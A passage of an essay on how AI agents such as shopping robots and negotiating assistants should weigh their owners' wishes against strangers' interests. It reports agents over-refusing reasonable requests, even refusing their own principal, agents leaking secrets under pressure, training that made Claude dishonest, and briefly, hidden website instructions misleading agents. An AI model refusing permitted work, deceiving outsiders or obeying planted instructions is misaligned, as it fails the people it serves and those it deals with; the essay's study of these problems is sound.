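The researchers also asked seven planning and robotics experts to set limits on the car, both by changing its reward and by writing a separate test. The car could drive too fast for the conditions at most once per trip on average, and could never drive at high speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. When the experts changed the reward, most of their cars either broke the limits or drove more slowly than necessary. When they wrote a separate test, every car met the limits and took the fastest permitted route. Writing the test took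 24 minutes on average, compared with 45 for changing the reward. Seven people is a small sample, and the task suited the separate test because "at most once on average" translates directly into a tolerance.

All the cars that met the limits through a separate test broke the milder rule exactly once, because they were allowed to and it saved time. A robot allowed to push in at most once a month would therefore do so every month, probably on the day with the longest line, whether or not its owner was in a hurry.

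An outright ban has the opposite fault. If the designer forbids reaching the counter ahead of anyone who came earlier, the robot must refuse even when all nine people wave it forward. The ban should cover only going ahead *without their agreement*, so the robot needs a way to recognize agreement. Svegliato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as the description of the situation it is given. Their example is a car with limits for pedestrians but none for wildlife. They recommend explaining such gaps in the owner's manual, which helps the owner more than the animals.

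Sometimes every plan would break one of the agent's limits. For example, a driverless car may have to wait near a pharmacy when every legal space is full and its limits forbid both illegal stopping and circling. Svegliato and colleagues say the developer should then reconsider the system. For an errand, it is simpler to accept a result in which the agent goes home and tells the owner it couldn't finish. The designer should include that option from the start, because a machine that must always complete its task will need exceptions to its limits.

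Writing the limits for every kind of errand takes a lot of work. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) presents a prototype that uses a language model to help. An expert describes the task and chooses general principles, such as privacy. The model drafts specific rules, and the expert corrects and ranks them before a planning program uses them. This seems a sensible use of language models, which have learned many norms that they fail to apply during a task, as NormAct showed. But if a household robot's owner reviewed the rules, she could delete the one about queuing. The designer must also specify whose interests matter. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein add this idea to their earlier method in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*. If a designer listed only the people in the owner's household, the robot would be considerate to them but rude to other people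 in shops.

### Comparing what the owner wants with what is acceptable

Rossi and Mattei propose ranking the possible actions twice, once by the user's preferences and once by ethics. They store both rankings as conditional preference networks, the kind of diagram that Awad and colleagues extended for queue-jumping. The agent measures the distance between the two networks. If the distance is below a threshold, the agent does what the user prefers. If not, it works down the user's list until it reaches an action within a second threshold of the ethical ranking.

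Suppose the woman who wants her parcel ranks the robot's options, from best to worst, as pushing in, asking to go ahead, joining the back and returning another day. The robot asks to go ahead if the second threshold is loose, and joins the back if it is strict. Neither threshold requires putting a value on each minute, but somebody has to choose the thresholds, and they serve much the same purpose as w. Also, because the first check compares the networks as a whole, a woman who is considerate about everything except queues might pass it, and the robot would then push in as she prefers.

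In another approach they describe, the agent learns its limits from examples. A parent marks some films as suitable for the children and others as unsuitable, and a recommendation program learns to recommend suitable films even when an unsuitable one would get a better response. The designer can set how far these learned limits override the reward. For a shop robot, the examples would have to come from somebody who stands in queues, because the robot's owner would mostly see how quickly the parcel arrived.

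Rossi and Mattei also point out that a system made of well-behaved parts may not behave well as a whole. For example, a woman's calendar program and her travel program might each reserve a table for the same dinner. Each program keeps to its limit of one table, but the restaurant still loses a table to the duplicate booking.

### Asking when unsure

An agent that doesn't know the facts can ask somebody. Suppose the robot can't tell whether the nine people are queuing or just browsing, and w is 3. If p is the chance that they are queuing, going straight to the counter scores 99 − 27p on average. Standing behind them scores 90 either way. Asking the nearest customer takes ten seconds of the robot's time and ten of hers, which lowers the score by about 0.7 points. The robot can then act on the answer, and scores about 98.3 − 9p on average. Asking is the best choice whenever p is between about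 4 and 93 per cent, so the robot should ask unless it is nearly certain.

However, an agent can be certain and wrong. A model that fails to detect the line, as many in NormAct did, would in effect set p near zero and never ask. Asking works best for an agent that already detects most norms and can identify when it might have missed one.

It also matters whom the robot asks. The owner knows how urgent the parcel is, but she can't see the shop and she benefits if the robot goes first. The customers can see the line, and the robot would be taking their turns. If the owner has to answer four questions about a parcel, sending the robot may save her no effort, but a customer usually won't mind answering one.

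The AI companies' published rules cover asking the user more than asking anyone else. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks its Claude models to find the most plausible reading of a request and to seek clarification when it is genuinely ambiguous. OpenAI (2025), in its Model Spec, tells its models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. But a woman who wants her parcel quickly has made a clear request without saying what nine strangers in the shop expect, which she may not know.

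### What AI companies tell their models about third parties

Riedl and Desai complain that computer science has thought too little about the outsiders an agent deals with. Anthropic accounts for such outsiders by distinguishing principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from people whose interests Claude should consider, such as third parties in a conversation. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests.

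This would rule out pushing past nine people, which is inconsiderate, but it is less clear whether it would rule out booking four tables for one diner. The agent can be honest and polite to all four restaurants, and it never speaks to the people who find them full. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, but says that rules make sense where their absence would give people a reason to manipulate the model. Queues are such a case, because if an agent can be persuaded to push in, its principal will often claim an emergency.

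Anthropic also lets operators, the companies that build on Claude, adjust its behaviour within limits. Claude should follow an unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it and the potential for harm is low. A delivery company could tell its agents never to let anybody go ahead of them, and the instruction might meet both conditions, since speed is a legitimate aim and each person loses only a minute. Claude is also supposed to consider those people's wellbeing, but if it considers each person separately, the lost minute may seem too small to matter.

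OpenAI ranks instructions from itself, developers and users in what it calls the chain of command. *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that an agent should fill in the details of a vague task while carefully controlling its side effects in the real world. The Model Spec also warns that outsiders may mislead the agent, for example with instructions hidden in a website, and that the agent may harm outsiders by spreading inaccurate information.

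The idea of a side effect fits some errands better than others. A false tip on a police website is plainly a side effect. But when a robot cuts in line, the same people buy the same things in a different order, so a model designed to detect damage may detect none. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues quote AI safety researchers who describe avoiding side effects as a substitute for what people really care about, which is avoiding harm to others.

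Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. The code takes priority over an operator's policies, which take priority over the user's instructions, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). Models must stay within the scope people have authorized. They should also weigh the likelihood, severity, scale and reversibility of harm against the drawbacks of refusing a legitimate request. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model must fail a task if completing it would break one of the code's rules.

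That is the right instruction for an errand, since a robot that comes home without the parcel does far less harm than one that does whatever it takes to get it. It would also cover an agent that gets round a website's limit on bookings, if that limit is part of what defines the agent's permissions. But it applies only where the code contains a rule to break, and the code's absolute bans concern things like weapons and child abuse. A minute's delay would instead be weighed as a harm, and its severity is about as low as possible. Its scale could still be large if a million robots did the same thing, provided that the model considers all of them and not just its own errand.

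ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that the company is asking the public how situations with several agents should affect the rules in its draft code. This question matters for queues and bookings because nine robots could make up a shop's whole line, even if one would be only a novelty. Microsoft has not yet trained any models on the draft and plans to use a revised version from 2027.

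### Loyalty to one side

A June 2026 study by Li and Shi gives the clearest measurements of whether agents stay loyal to the person they represent while talking to somebody else. In one example, an agent is selling a car for $15,000. The owner would accept $12,000 but doesn't want the buyer to know. When the buyer asks for the owner's lowest price, the agent tells him.

The researchers wrote 75 such conversations and tested 13 models on a core set of 36. None of the models was among the newest on sale in December. An agent failed if it revealed a secret, gave way under pressure or refused something it should have done. Nine models failed in less than 20 per cent of cases. Three failed in 54 to 75 per cent, mostly because they refused reasonable requests, such as summarizing the principal's own notes.

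Li and Shi then gave the agents seven rules, including one to treat the other party as a stranger whose credentials, urgency and appeals to reasonableness are negotiating tactics. The rules made little difference to the nine better models as a group, but they raised the average failure rate of the three that refused too much from about 60 to 75 per cent on the core set. In a separate set of 12 conversations, the rules led an agent to refuse its own principal nine times because it mistook her for the stranger. Labelling each message with the kind of person the agent was talking to reduced these refusals to three.

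A rule like this may suit an agent that is selling a car, but it would work badly for a robot queuing in a shop. If a woman behind the robot says that her child has a fever and asks to go ahead, she is a stranger with an urgent story, so the rule would make the robot treat her as an opponent, even though its owner loses almost nothing by letting her through.

The researchers conclude that the trade-off between leaking secrets and refusing too much may be a structural limit, since five attempts to avoid it failed. Their evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, because most of the attempts used small models. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed only about 5.5 per cent of the time overall, so it rarely made either mistake, although its score varied a lot between runs.

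They also cite a case at Anthropic that bears more directly on third parties. The company had trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and found that this had contributed to dishonest behaviour. It dropped the training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at getting good deals. This suggests that training an agent to protect its principal can by itself make the agent less trustworthy to outsiders, though one pair of models isn't enough evidence that toughness and honesty always conflict.

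Almost everything in the study measures whether the agent served its principal, who is also the customer of companies like Pine AI. One category covers keeping other people's secrets, such as the names of witnesses, but an agent loses no marks for taking more than its fair share. An equally careful test of how the agent treats strangers would have them rate it.

### Who should set how pushy an agent is

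Somebody has to choose w, or the thresholds and limits that replace it. The owner is the worst person to choose, because she saves time and other people lose it. Even a setting that looks considerate can favour her heavily. A robot that counts a stranger's minute as 99 per cent of its own would still push past all nine people. In Köbis and colleagues' experiment, most people who could turn a dial between accuracy and profit moved it away from honesty, and they would probably turn down a dial marked "patience" too.

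The maker knows much more than any owner about what its machines do, and it can test them before selling them. But owners choose which machines to buy, so a company whose robots always wait will lose customers to one whose robots save their owners nine minutes a trip. A maker that wants to do the right thing therefore needs its competitors to be under the same limit.

That is an argument for a public minimum, and people already have a say in many of the places where robots would wait. A shopkeeper can post a rule that robots go to the back of the queue. A city can decide how long an empty car may stand at the kerb. Rossi and Mattei want consumer groups, civil society groups and the affected communities to help decide on ethical limits, and stress that these limits differ between cultures and change over time. Microsoft held focus groups with the public and gave everyone six weeks to comment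 on its draft. Consultations like that are good for general principles, but they are too slow and broad to settle where the queue starts in a particular bakery.

When people disagree, Svegliato and colleagues suggest allowing only plans that pass every affected person's moral test. This protects everybody, but each added test rules out some plans, and one unreasonable person could keep the robot from entering the shop, so somebody accountable to the public has to decide which objections count.

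The companies' own rules already provide the right structure for dividing control of the agent. The maker sets outer limits, operators adjust the agent within them, and users adjust it within whatever the operator allows. No one in this structure represents the people in the line. They shouldn't be able to give the robot orders, since any passer-by could then send it away. But a public rule could set the outer limit on their behalf, for example that a machine may not go ahead of people who came first unless they agree.

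Within that limit, the owner should make the choices that burden only her, such as how long her robot waits before giving up, how much it may spend and how many strangers it lets through. She could also tell it that the parcel is urgent. That would give the robot a reason to ask the others whether it may go first, but the urgency shouldn't change what happens if they say no.
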